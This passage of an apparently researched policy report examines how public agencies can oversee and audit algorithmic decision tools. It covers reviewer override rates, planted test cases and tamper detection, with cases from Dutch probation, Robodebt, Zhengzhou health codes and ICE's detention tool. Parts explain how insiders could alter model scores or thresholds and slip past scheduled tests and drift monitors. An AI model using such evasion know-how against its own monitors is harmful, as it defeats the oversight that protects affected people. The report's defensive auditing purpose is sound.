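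If making a provisional decision before seeing the AI's output adds five minutes to each review, 10,000 cases will take about 833 more hours. The office could use this method for one case in ten, chosen at random, which would add about 83 hours, and compare the results with the other cases. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals saw the AI's grades alongside each pair of applicants, so it doesn't show how much a provisional decision would help. When the AI's output is a language model's summary, the method also removes most of the summary's benefit, because the caseworker has to read the documents it was supposed to save her from reading.

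Accepting and rejecting should take about the same effort, so that a caseworker who is behind has no reason to prefer accepting. The office can ask for a one-sentence reason and one page reference in both cases, have the software prepare both letters, and count either result as one finished case. An extra minute per acceptance adds up to 167 hours of work a month. Caseworkers may start pasting the same sentence every time, so someone has to read a few of the reasons.

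The caseworker also needs the original documents. If she sees only a score and a summary that leaves out a payslip, she can't know the payslip exists. When someone requests a review of an automated decision, the ICO recommends that the reviewer have access to all relevant data, the original facts the system used, and any new evidence from the person affected. The same access is just as useful before the decision. One drawback is reduced privacy, since more staff see payslips and medical letters, so the office should record who opens them.

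Caseworkers won't reject outputs if they expect to be punished for it. The ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019). In practice, the agency has to treat a wrong override no more harshly than a wrong acceptance. If it investigates every override that leads to an overpayment but never a wrongly accepted suspension that leaves a family without money, its staff will learn to agree with the system.

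This protection also has a drawback, because some overrides will be mistaken or careless, and an office that never questions them can't correct its reviewers. The office can reasonably discuss a sample of both acceptances and overrides with the reviewers who made them, and keep the results out of pay decisions.

### What the override rate can show

An *override rate* is the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers reject. It's easy to calculate from records of overrides, and regulators favour it. Data Protection Report describes the ICO's 2019 advice that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, because their decisions may effectively count as solely automated. ADGM, the international financial centre in Abu Dhabi, gives similar advice and adds that organisations should analyse why reviewers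 accept or reject recommendations.

A low override rate is hard to interpret, however. Suppose reviewers override 100 of 10,000 recommendations, or 1%. They caught every error if the system was wrong in exactly those 100 cases, but they missed at least 400 errors if it was wrong in 500.

A high override rate is also ambiguous, since the system may be bad or the reviewers may be replacing sound recommendations with their own prejudices. And if managers set a target of, say, 5%, reviewers can meet it by overriding recommendations at random. The rate is more useful for comparing reviewers. If one reviewer overrides 0.1% of recommendations and colleagues with similar cases override 3%, managers have reason to ask why, though the answer may be innocent.

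### Planting test cases

To find out how many errors reviewers catch, the office needs cases in which it already knows the right answer. It can make some:

1. Someone outside the review team writes 50 realistic claims in which the system's recommendation is wrong. In some, the payslip contradicts the stated income. In others, the score is low although the lease is an obvious forgery.
2. The same person writes another 50 in which the recommendation is right.
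3. The software mixes these claims into the ordinary work over a month, marked so that no letter goes out and no payment changes.
4. Reviewers know that test cases exist but can't tell which ones they are.
5. The office counts how many wrong recommendations the reviewers rejected, and how many right ones.

Without the second set, a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

If the reviewers reject 20 of the 50 wrong recommendations, the best estimate is that they catch 40% of such errors. But 50 cases is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 28% to 54%. With 200 cases and 80 caught, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%. Two hundred test cases at 12 minutes each take 40 hours of reviewers' time, plus the work of writing them.

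These intervals are too wide for judging individuals. If one caseworker gets ten of the wrong recommendations and catches four, the interval for her catch rate is about 17% to 69%. Disciplining her on that basis would be unfair and would encourage the whole team to focus on spotting tests. It makes more sense to use the results to change the procedure, for example by moving the payslip to the first screen, and then test again.

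The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones. If every test case contains a forged lease, the office learns only how well its staff spot forged leases. The test cases should include the kinds of manipulation the office worries about, such as a summary that omits a document in the tenant's favour. The office should also replace the cases regularly, because reviewers will talk about them.

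A catch rate of 40% is poor if reviewers are supposed to stop every wrong decision, but it's much better for detecting tampering. If tampering produces ten visibly wrong recommendations, and reviewers catch each with a 40% chance independently of the others, the chance that they miss all ten is less than 1%. This only works if reviewers report what they find. A caseworker who corrects a strange score without reporting it helps one tenant, but nobody else learns that the system may be compromised. The rejection screen could have a box labelled "this looks like a system fault", which sends the case to the people responsible for security.

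### Bribed and pressured reviewers

Officials who can override a system can use that power to do favours. If a caseworker can continue a payment despite a high fraud score, an applicant can bribe her to do it. Hausenkamph points out that automation bias leaves officials less room for favours. A review procedure that makes staff more independent of the system therefore also makes them more worth bribing.

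Random assignment makes it harder to bribe a reviewer. If the software assigns each file at random to one of 16 reviewers, an applicant who has bribed one of them has only about a 6% chance that his file will reach her. For this to work, reviewers mustn't be able to swap files or pick them from a list, and the office should question any applicant who withdraws and resubmits the same claim several times. Rotating staff between districts or types of case also makes lasting arrangements with applicants harder, but the office loses expertise. A caseworker who has worked in one district for five years may know things her replacement won't, such as which employer has closed and which landlord writes false leases.

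The office could send the same random share of overrides and acceptances to a second reviewer who can't see the first decision. Checking one case in 20 would take another 100 hours a month. Random checks are better than requiring a second person to approve every override. That requirement would catch some bribes, but it would also make rejecting an output slower than accepting it, which gives honest caseworkers a reason to accept.

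Checking acceptances matters because a corrupt reviewer may not have to override anything. If an insider has already lowered his friend's score, the reviewer only has to accept the result, and her approval will look like the thousands of others she has given. If most reviewers accept such results anyway, the insider doesn't need to bribe one.

A manager can also put pressure on a caseworker without ever asking her to make a false decision, for example by remarking that her team has too many overrides this month. The office can give her some protection by having the second reviewer report to a different manager and by letting staff raise concerns about such remarks outside their line of management.

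### Changes too small to see in one file

Even an honest, skilled and unhurried reviewer can miss tampering that affects many cases slightly. Suppose 1,200 of the month's 10,000 claims come from one district. The system normally recommends suspending payment on 96 of them, which score above the threshold of 0.75. Someone then makes the model add 0.03 to every score from the district, and the number of recommended suspensions there rises to 132.

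The 36 additional suspensions are spread among 16 reviewers, so each sees two or three in a month. A typical one has a score of 0.77 and a plausible reason, such as high rent and a missing payslip. The file doesn't show the reviewer that the score should have been 0.74. Even if she correctly judges the case to be borderline, it won't seem unusual, because borderline cases turn up every day.

It would help if the reviewer decided before seeing the score, because her first judgement would not depend on the altered number. She might still defer to the score once she saw it. Altered scores would also distort which files get a careful review in an office that reviews some files carefully and others quickly. The office would spend 12 minutes each on 36 more files from that district, and one minute on each remaining file.

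Tampering in the other direction is even harder for her to see. If an insider subtracts 0.03 from the scores of claims that use a certain landlord's address, some drop below the threshold and the system recommends continuing those payments. These recommendations look like the thousands of others the office approves. Finding either change requires comparing groups of cases over time, using figures that a caseworker reviewing one claim doesn't have.

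## Detecting tampering in operation and repairing its effects

The district's 36 extra suspensions are obvious in the monthly totals, though no caseworker could spot them from their own files. If the usual suspension rate of 8% still applied, chance would produce 132 or more suspensions among 1,200 claims less than once in 5,000 months. An office that tracks these totals can start looking for a cause within weeks.

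### Checking a running system

US and Canadian rules call for monitoring but leave the method to the agency. The Executive Office of the President requires testing and periodic human review "where feasible", and monitoring that can detect changes in the data and the context of use as well as in the system. Question 12.19 in the Government of Canada's questionnaire asks whether a department has processes to detect changes in the system's performance over time. A benefits office could use these:

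| Check | How often | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun fixed test cases | Daily | Changes to the model or settings that affect those cases | Changes that affect only other cases |
| Compare the live version's hash with the approved one | Hourly | Any change to the files | False data; errors or backdoors in the approved version |
| Compare outcome rates by office and group | Monthly | Small changes to many cases | Changes to a few cases |
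| Have an independent team decide a random sample afresh | Monthly | Wrong results, whatever the cause | Rare alterations |

Test cases are only as reliable as their expected answers, so someone outside the programme should work these out from the adopted rules, by hand or with separate software. If the office instead uses the system's first-day outputs as the expected answers, the tests can show that its answers have not changed since then, but not that they were ever correct.

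An administrator who knows that the tests run at two in the morning can restore the proper threshold at one and tamper with it again at three. Running the tests and the hash comparison at random times makes this harder. If the model always gives the same score for the same input, the office can also rerun every real decision the next day on a clean copy of the approved version that a separate team holds. Rerunning 10,000 claims a month takes very little computing for a simple scoring model. A mismatch on even one claim means that a different version scored it or that someone changed the result afterwards. This works poorly for language models, because their answers to the same input vary.

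The office has to decide how large a change in an outcome rate should trigger an inquiry. Suppose it tracks five types of household in each of 40 offices, which makes 200 rates a month. If it investigates every rate more than two standard deviations (a measure of ordinary spread) from normal, it will get about nine false alarms a month. With a limit of three, it will get about one every two months. The rise from 96 to 132 is nearly four standard deviations, so the higher limit would still catch it.

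These figures assume that rates vary only by chance. Suspensions may also rise for legitimate reasons, such as the closure of a large employer in the district, so an alarm justifies an inquiry but doesn't prove tampering. An insider could also avoid triggering the alarm by raising scores slightly each month. To catch this, the office should compare each month with the same month a year earlier as well as with the previous month.

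### How many decisions to decide afresh

The independent team should get the original documents but not the system's score or the caseworker's decision. The number of cases it needs to review depends on how rare the tampering is.

Suppose someone has altered 1% of decisions. A randomly chosen decision then has a 0.99 chance of being unaltered, and the chance that *n* of them are all unaltered is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of drawing at least one altered decision, this number must be no more than 0.05:

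*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1

The team therefore needs 299 cases. If it spots only 40% of the altered cases it reads, as the reviewers did in the earlier example, it will recognise an altered decision in 0.4% of its cases, so 0.996 replaces 0.99 in the formula.

| Share of decisions altered | Share of altered cases the team spots | Cases needed for a 95% chance | Hours at 12 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
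| 1% | 100% | 299 | 60 |
| 1% | 40% | 748 | 150 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 2,995 | 599 |
| 0.1% | 40% | 7,488 | 1,498 |

The formula slightly overstates the number of cases needed when the sample is a large share of all decisions. If an insider alters ten of a month's 10,000 decisions, a random sample of about 2,600 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

An altered decision won't stand out in the results, because honest people also disagree. If the team and the caseworkers normally differ in 10% of cases, a sample of 299 will produce about 30 disagreements, of which perhaps three will come from tampering. The team has to trace each disagreement to its cause by rerunning the claim on the approved version and comparing the stored data with the tenant's documents.

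The team can use outcome rates to decide which cases to sample. The 36 extra suspensions are only 0.36% of the office's 10,000 decisions, so the team would need to sample 831 decisions from the whole office to have a 95% chance of including one. The extra suspensions are 3% of the district's claims and 27% of its suspensions, so the team would need 99 cases if it sampled from the district's claims, or ten if it sampled only from the district's suspensions.

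### Tampering aimed at a few people

Suppose an insider alters the decisions of three people he has a grudge against. A random sample of 748 from the month's 10,000 decisions has about a 21% chance of including at least one of them. If the team spots 40% of the altered cases it reviews, its chance of finding any is about 9%. The team would have to decide about 6,300 cases afresh to have a 95% chance of including even one altered decision. Three decisions are also too few to show up in any office's totals.

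Rerunning every decision would expose an insider who had altered the model or its settings, but not one who had entered false incomes in the stored data, because the rerun would use the same false incomes.

The three people are more likely to notice. A tenant knows what she earned in March, and if the decision letter gives a different figure, she can challenge it. To do so, she needs a letter that states the facts behind the decision and an appeal that she can afford to bring. The person who hears the appeal has to check her payslip, because rerunning the claim with the false income would reproduce the mistake.

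Appeals staff may correct the tenant's income without asking how it came to be wrong. The office should have them record which information was false and which account last changed it. Staff may then trace three appeals in different months to the same account. The office should have the same details recorded for complaints to an ombudsman or a member of parliament.

A lack of complaints doesn't prove that nothing is wrong, since some people don't appeal even when they are right, and nobody appeals against a decision in their own favour. A losing bidder may challenge a contract, but hardly anyone will challenge a stranger's housing benefit. To find decisions that wrongly favour someone, an office depends on random checks of approved claims and on comparing changes in its registers with the list of authorised changes.

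### The Dutch probation service's risk scores

In February 2026 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a report on the algorithms that the country's three probation organisations use. Staff at these organisations advise prosecutors and courts on suspects and offenders. For each person they must run OXREC, a tool that estimates the chance of reoffending within two years and rates it low, medium or high. They ran it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

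The inspectorate found that OXREC had never worked correctly since the organisations began using it in 2018. The faults were errors, not tampering:

- The software used the formula for prisoners on people who were not in prison, and the formula for people outside prison on prisoners.
- In estimates of general reoffending, it gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571.
- It treated everyone as if they had no severe mental illness.
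- To avoid using ethnicity, the organisations had removed the question about migration background, but the software then gave everyone 30.75% of the weight for having one.

The inspectorate estimated the effects by running every possible combination of answers through the faulty and the correct calculation.

| Risk category | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
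| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

These are estimates from simulations, not counts of real people, and the true shares could differ if some combinations are much more common than others. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), gives a less precise figure of about a quarter.

Checks that look for changes would have missed these faults, because the software had been wrong from the start. Its hash would have matched the approved version, and its results would have looked consistent from year to year. But the correct formulas and weights were public. Using them to score a few invented suspects, and comparing the results with the software's scores, would probably have revealed the swapped formulas within a day. The organisations tested the software too little to catch this, and they never repeated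 the study of Dutch offenders that preceded the launch.

The software also contained an error that the swap happened to cancel out. It treated people who had been in prison for less than six months as if they had not been there, but because the formulas were swapped, these people still got the correct one. Repairing only the swap would have given them the wrong formula. An office should therefore repeat all its tests after every repair, and the inspectorate recommends verifying the software again after each change.

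In July 2025 the inspectorate told the directors of the three organisations its findings. The organisations corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but continued to use OXREC until 12 February 2026, according to the Directoraat-Generaal Straffen en Beschermen's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). At the usual rate, staff would have run it about 25,000 more times in those seven months.

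*Het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026) reports that the relevant state secretary told parliament an earlier pause would not have been responsible because staff first needed new working arrangements. Under these arrangements, staff assess the risk with the same structured questionnaire as before, but a colleague rather than OXREC checks the result. Finding a second reader for tens of thousands of reports takes considerable effort, but the organisations would have needed much less time if they had prepared and tested this fallback in advance.

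The government also said that it could not establish whether the faults had led to different advice or sentences, because nobody can reconstruct a human judgement afterwards. That is true, but the organisations could probably still recalculate many of the scores. The inspectorate wrote that they could have retrained OXREC on data they had collected since 2018, which suggests that they still have many of the answers that staff entered. They could use those answers to find the people whose category was wrong, and offer a review to anyone whose sentence or release might still depend on it. The 97 published court rulings that the inspectorate found mentioning OXREC would be a sensible place to begin.

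Jessica Westerik, director of the largest of the organisations, could not rule out that the tool had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely, according to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026). It is hard to know whether she is right without recalculated scores.

### What to do when a check finds something

Suppose a benefits office discovers on a Tuesday afternoon that the hash of its running model doesn't match the approved one. Restoring the approved version immediately would stop the harm but could destroy the evidence of what happened. The office can avoid this by acting in the following order:

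1. **Hold the results.** Staff stop decision letters and payment changes from going out, and leave the system as it is.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Someone outside the team that runs the system copies the model, settings, logs and access records, computes their hashes and deposits the copies with an outside body. The office also stops all routine deletion.
3. **Suspend the system.** It stays off until the office knows how the change got in, because whoever made it may be able to make it again.
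4. **Switch to the manual process.** Caseworkers decide claims from the original documents.
5. **Find the affected decisions.** The version recorded with each decision shows which ones the altered model scored. If those records are missing or unreliable, the office should go back to the last date on which it verified the model.
6. **Reopen the decisions and tell the people affected.** The office shouldn't wait for them to appeal.

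The office should start reporting to regulators and the police as soon as the evidence is safe. It may have to withhold some details from the public while it identifies a suspect, but it can resume a tenant's payments without explaining how someone altered the model.

The manual process is the hardest part to improvise. An office with three reviewers could properly decide only 1,875 of a month's 10,000 claims, so it has to decide in advance which claims to review first, where it can borrow staff, and what happens to people whose claims must wait. A benefits office can keep paying most tenants in the meantime, but an agency that decides on detention has no equally safe default, so it needs enough trained people to decide every case without the software. An office could test whether its plan is realistic by working without the system for one day a year.

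### Duties to suspend and report

Article 26(5) of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to suspend use of a high-risk system if they have reason to believe that using it according to the instructions may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

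A lawyer could argue that the duty to suspend doesn't cover tampering, because its wording refers to use according to the provider's instructions. If an administrator has secretly lowered the threshold, the office is arguably no longer using the system that way. A public body's own rules should therefore require it to suspend the system after any unexplained change.

A "serious incident" includes a death, serious harm to someone's health and the infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*. Wrongly suspended benefits would most likely have to qualify as an infringement of fundamental rights. The provider then has to report to the authorities immediately, within these limits from Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*:

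| Kind of incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after the provider learns of it |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The first report can be incomplete if necessary. The European Commission's *Article 73* also requires the provider to investigate, and to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. A supplier that responds to a suspected backdoor by quickly installing a clean model could break this rule. An agency that develops its own system is the provider and has these duties.

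The inspectorate considers OXREC a high-risk system but expects most of the Act's requirements to apply to it only from 2030, as with other systems that public bodies already use.

Data protection law may require a separate report. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide* points out that reporting under the AI Act doesn't replace the notice of a personal data breach under Article 33 of the GDPR. The GDPR's definition of a breach includes the unlawful alteration of personal data, so it can cover an insider who changes a tenant's recorded income. The normal deadline is 72 hours, compared with 15 days under the AI Act.

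In the United States, a memo from the Executive Office of the President requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that isn't performing at an appropriate level. They must stop using it if they can't properly reduce the risk. The memo's minimum practices set no deadline for reporting an incident, and although they provide for appeals, they don't require agencies to reopen past decisions on their own initiative.

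In question 5.8 of Canada's questionnaire, a department states whether a non-automated alternative is "planned and available" if the system is down for an extended period. The department can answer yes without stating how many cases the alternative can handle or whether anyone has tried it. Question 2.12 covers what would happen if the department didn't deploy the system, and one possible answer is that it couldn't deliver the service at all. A department that gives this answer and also claims to have an alternative should have to explain how both can be true.

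### Reopening 4,200 decisions

Suppose the altered model ran for just under two weeks and scored 4,200 claims. The office reruns them all on the version that was lawfully in force at the time, using each claim's data as of the day it was decided. The recommendation differs in 63 cases, or 1.5%.

Decisions beyond those 63 may also need correcting, because caseworkers saw the scores, and a score can influence a decision without changing the recommendation. A caseworker may be willing to override a score of 0.76 but not one of 0.95, even though the system recommends suspension at both. The office therefore sorts the claims by how much the output changed.

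| Result of the rerun | Claims | What the office could do |
|---|---|---|
| The altered model recommended suspension and the approved one doesn't | 41 | Resume any suspended payments at once and pay the arrears |
| The approved model recommends suspension and the altered one didn't | 22 | Have a caseworker review the claim, and keep paying in the meantime |
| The recommendation is the same, but the score differs by 0.05 or more | 410 | Have a caseworker who hasn't seen either score decide afresh |
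| The recommendation is the same and the score is nearly the same | 3,727 | Decide a random sample afresh, and review the others on request |

Caseworkers had overridden nine of the 41 wrong recommendations to suspend, so 32 households lost payments. The 22 households in the second row did nothing to cause the alteration. Since a high score isn't proof of fraud, the office shouldn't demand money back just because the approved model would have flagged those households.

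Deciding the 410 claims again from scratch takes 82 hours. For the 3,727, the office can reuse the sampling formula. If the team decides 299 of them from scratch and finds nothing wrong, the office can be reasonably confident that fewer than 1%, or about 37, have a problem that the team would recognise. If the team finds a problem, it should find out why it happened and widen the search.

The office could instead redo the decisions on all 4,137 claims outside the original 63. This would take 827 hours, more than two months' work for three reviewers, while new claims waited. For housing benefit, reviewing the sample is a better use of their time. If the decisions concerned detention, the agency should redo every one, because even a small chance that tampering has put someone in a cell justifies the extra work.

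Everyone in the group should get a letter, including the 3,727. A tenant who knows what happened could argue that a decision made with an unapproved model is invalid whatever the result, and national law will determine whether she is right. The letter should explain in plain language what happened, whether the rerun changed her result and how to request a review. The appeal period should restart on the day she receives it. Some tenants will worry unnecessarily, and the office will have to answer their questions, but they would have more reason to distrust the office if they learned about the tampering from a newspaper.

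Back payments may not cover the whole loss. A household that missed its rent may have paid late fees, borrowed money or lost its home, so the office needs to give people a simple way to claim for these losses. It also has to correct any wrong results it sent to other agencies and remove the altered decisions from its training data, because the next model could learn from them.

### The cost of late repair

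Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the government ran in the second half of the 2010s, shows why speed matters. The system's design was unlawful from the start, though nobody had tampered with it. To find people who had been overpaid, it compared their benefit records with tax office records of their yearly earnings. It often spread those earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, even though the amount of benefit depended on what a person had earned in each fortnight.

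Suppose a woman earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half. The calculation would give her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. The government would then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to, and she would have to find old payslips to prove her entitlement.

The government eventually accepted that it had no lawful basis for debts calculated only in this way, and promised to refund them. By then it had to trace people affected by several years of decisions and settle a class action. Refunds couldn't undo the hardship and distress of people who had spent years repaying money they didn't owe.

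The longer a fault continues, the more decisions an office has to repair. If an alteration wrongly suspends payments to 32 households a month, an office that finds it after one month has 32 households to repay. After two years it has up to 768, and some of the people affected will have moved away, lost their documents or died.

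## When those in charge order the manipulation

A benefits office can correct a secret change to its fraud threshold within weeks if its leaders want to. But if the minister ordered the change, the people who would suspend the system, preserve the logs and write to the tenants all work for the minister. Two-person approval gives little protection because one superior can instruct both people. The cybersecurity paragraph in Article 15 of the EU's AI Act mainly addresses attacks by outsiders. The remaining checks depend on people the minister can't command, and on whether those people can find out what happened.

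### Red health codes in Zhengzhou

During the pandemic, Chinese cities and provinces ran phone apps that gave each person a coloured code. People with a green code could use public places and transport, while a red code marked a possible infection and meant quarantine. Whether or not AI set the colours, officials shared a system whose output determined where people could go.

In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Many depositors planned to protest on 13 June in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. Their health codes turned red when they arrived or while they were still planning the trip, according to Caixin's *Red Flag in Henan's Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022).

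The city's discipline authorities later found that two officials had made the decision and three other people had carried it out. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* gives their roles and penalties:

| Person | Position | Role | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of social governance at the city's epidemic command centre; senior Communist Party official for legal affairs | Decided | Dismissed from his party and government posts |
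| Zhang Linlin | Feng's deputy at the command centre; head of the city's Communist Youth League | Decided | Serious party warning and demotion |
| Chen Chong and Zhao Yong | Officials responsible for social stability and health codes | Carried it out | Serious demerit for Chen, demerit for Zhao |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of Zhengzhou Big Data Development | Carried it out | Demerit |

They turned the codes of 1,317 depositors red. Of these people, 446 had reached Henan and 871 were elsewhere.

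The depositors exposed the scheme themselves. Qiu, a teacher in another province, scanned a Zhengzhou QR code at home and his health code turned red, but when he scanned the same QR code with his wife's phone, hers stayed green. When he called the city's hotline, staff blamed a database error, according to ABC17 News. Complaints spread on social media on 13 June, and two days later *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reported the allegations to an international audience. One depositor said her code and those of four relatives turned green again on 14 June, after heavy media coverage, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*.

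The discipline authorities announced their investigation on 17 June and published the result on 22 June. They found that Feng and Zhang had acted without authorisation and had broken the province's rules on health codes. But the investigators belonged to the same city's party and government system, and the reports mention no outside body that checked whether anyone more senior was involved. The announcement also didn't explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data. A lawyer told Sixth Tone that these were internal party punishments, and that holding anyone legally accountable would require a further investigation.

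Just over two weeks later, on 7 and 8 July, some depositors' codes turned red again. Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022) reports that nine of them, in different provinces, said they hadn't left their cities. One depositor said that about 400 people had planned to go to Zhengzhou that Friday. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during a system upgrade and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m.

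This may have been a second abuse, but the interviews can't establish that. The reporters interviewed depositors, so they would have found only depositors even if the upgrade had affected other people too. A list of every code that changed that night would have been much better evidence. If the city had given its logs to an independent body, that body could have compared the list with the banks' customers.

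### The US detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests people it believes have no right to stay in the country. It can release many of them while their cases continue, if they pose no danger and are likely to attend their hearings. Since 2013, officers across the country have used a scoring program, the Risk Classification Assessment, to help them decide. It originally had four possible recommendations: release, release on bond (a payment the person forfeits by not appearing), detention, or referral to a supervisor.

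ICE removed the bond recommendation around 2015, under President Obama, according to the complaint in The Intercept's *ACLU Complaint Against ICE for Running Rigged Detainee Release Algorithm* (2020). It removed the release recommendation in June 2017, under President Trump.

Reuters reported the second change in 2018, and ICE confirmed it. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, said the aim was to align the tool with an executive order to end "catch and release", according to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*. An ICE spokesman added that officers always made the final decision. He also said the tool could still make bond recommendations, which conflicts with the complaint.

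Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, measured how those final decisions changed. Because the software was altered on a single day, he could compare cases from just before and just after the change. The share of people released, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. ICE had also made the tool refer two-thirds fewer cases to supervisors, and the tool now recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

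Officers could have made up for this by overriding the tool more often, but they did so only slightly more, and supervisors became more likely to overrule those who did. Hausman also found that, before the change, officers had rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its detention recommendations.

In February 2020, the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) and the Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued on behalf of people detained by ICE's New York office. They had data because the NYCLU had asked for it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to federal records. ICE refused, and the NYCLU had to sue before it got the data, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. The plaintiffs alleged that the office had secretly stopped releasing almost anyone. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed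 the figures for them, so he wasn't a neutral observer of the dispute:

| New York office | January 2013 to 5 June 2017 | 6 June 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bond, all cases | 16% | Under 2% |
| Offered bond, all cases | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| Detained without bond, low-risk cases | 53% | 96% |

The fall in New York was much larger than the halving that Hausman later attributed to the software change. The two comparisons cover different cases and periods, but the difference suggests that the software change only partly explains the fall in New York. The plaintiffs alleged that the New York office had also adopted a blanket policy of its own.

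ICE replied that no such policy existed. One of its managers said that officers considered each person individually, and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges. This could explain a high detention rate, but it explains less well the sharp change among people the tool rated as low-risk.

In *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Hellerstein (2020) explained an order he had made on 31 March. He found that the plaintiffs could probably prove that the policy existed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*, the government had conceded that such a policy would conflict with immigration law, at least if ICE adopted it without first publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments. The judge ordered the New York office not to apply stricter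 practices than it had before 6 June 2017, and later gave it until 5 June 2020 to reconsider the detentions his order covered. The order didn't mention the software.

In December 2020 the plaintiffs returned to court, claiming that ICE had continued the policy. A settlement in March 2022 gave everyone arrested by the New York office the right to a fair assessment, according to PoliticsNY's *Bronx Defenders secure settlement with ICE to end its secret practice* (2022). No court had made a final ruling on whether the software change itself was unlawful.

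Three years later the plaintiffs' lawyers alleged that ICE had breached the settlement. According to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect in New York* (2025), the lawyers put the detention rate between January 2024 and February 2025 at 99.8%, with one person released and nobody offered bond. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so if the allegation is true, the practice outlasted the administration that introduced it.

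### Telling an unlawful order from a new policy

ICE's leaders could point to an elected president's order, while Feng and Zhang used a disease-control system against protesters. Five questions help to separate manipulation from lawful policy, here with an invented ministry that openly lowers its fraud threshold for comparison:

| Question | Zhengzhou | ICE's tool | The invented ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
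| Was there legal authority? | No, the change broke provincial rules | Disputed: the president had ordered stricter enforcement, but the law required individual decisions | Yes, under its benefit rules |
| Was there a published rule? | Yes, and officials ignored it | None that set out the change | Yes, although only an auditor sees the exact threshold |
| Did people get notice? | No | ICE confirmed the change after it had taken effect | Yes, before the start date |
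| Did the public get true reasons? | No, the hotline blamed a database error | The department gave a reason when journalists asked | Yes, in the published decision |
| Could someone independent review the result? | The reports mention no independent appeal | An immigration judge could, often after weeks or months | A tribunal can |

The Zhengzhou case was clearly manipulation, but the change to ICE's tool is harder to classify. A president can tell officers to use their discretion more strictly, and changing a tool that only advises does not change the law. However, officers followed the tool's advice to detain so consistently that removing "release" as a recommendation worked much like a new rule. If ICE had published the change as a rule, it would have been easier to defend and to challenge.

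ICE had already adjusted the tool less visibly. For *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish obtained its scoring rules through records requests and a lawsuit. They found that ICE had changed the points for some offences and the boundaries between risk levels, so that characteristics it had treated as low-risk became moderate-risk. One purpose was to make supervisors override the tool less often. An agency can therefore lower its override rate by making the software agree with its staff, so a lower rate does not show that either the software or the staff are right.

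### Checks that the leadership doesn't control

Outside bodies need access before they can challenge an order from the top, and a government has ways to limit it.

| Check | What access it needs | How a government can weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | A claimant who knows about the change, and records of the old and new versions | Withhold the records, deny that a policy exists, or make the claim expensive |
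| Audit offices | The running system, its logs and its staff, without the ministry's permission | Cut the budget, leave the top post vacant or ignore the findings |
| Data protection authorities | Records of who obtained personal data, from whom and why | Exempt policing and security, or appoint allies |
| Public registers | An entry for every system, with its possible outputs and latest change | Leave systems out or describe them vaguely |
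| Whistleblowers | A safe route to someone outside the chain of command, and permission to show them the evidence | Classify the evidence, or transfer and dismiss staff |
| Shared custody of keys and logs | Keys and copies that the ministry can't reach | Choose the custodians, or move decisions to another system |

Courts can order an agency to stop, which most of the others can't. But nearly 34 months passed between the change to ICE's tool and the judge's order, and the plaintiffs first had to win a separate lawsuit over records. The complaint also alleged that ICE gave people no hearing, lawyer or access to the evidence when it first decided to detain them. Someone in that position has little chance of discovering that the software can no longer recommend release. A law that requires agencies to publish such changes automatically would save future claimants that extra lawsuit.

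An audit office can choose a system to examine without waiting for a claimant, interview the administrators and compare the settings with the published rules. But it usually can't force a ministry to act on what it finds. The Dutch government, for example, let six algorithms keep running after they had failed an audit. The office can also report to parliament, which helps if parliament is willing to confront the minister.

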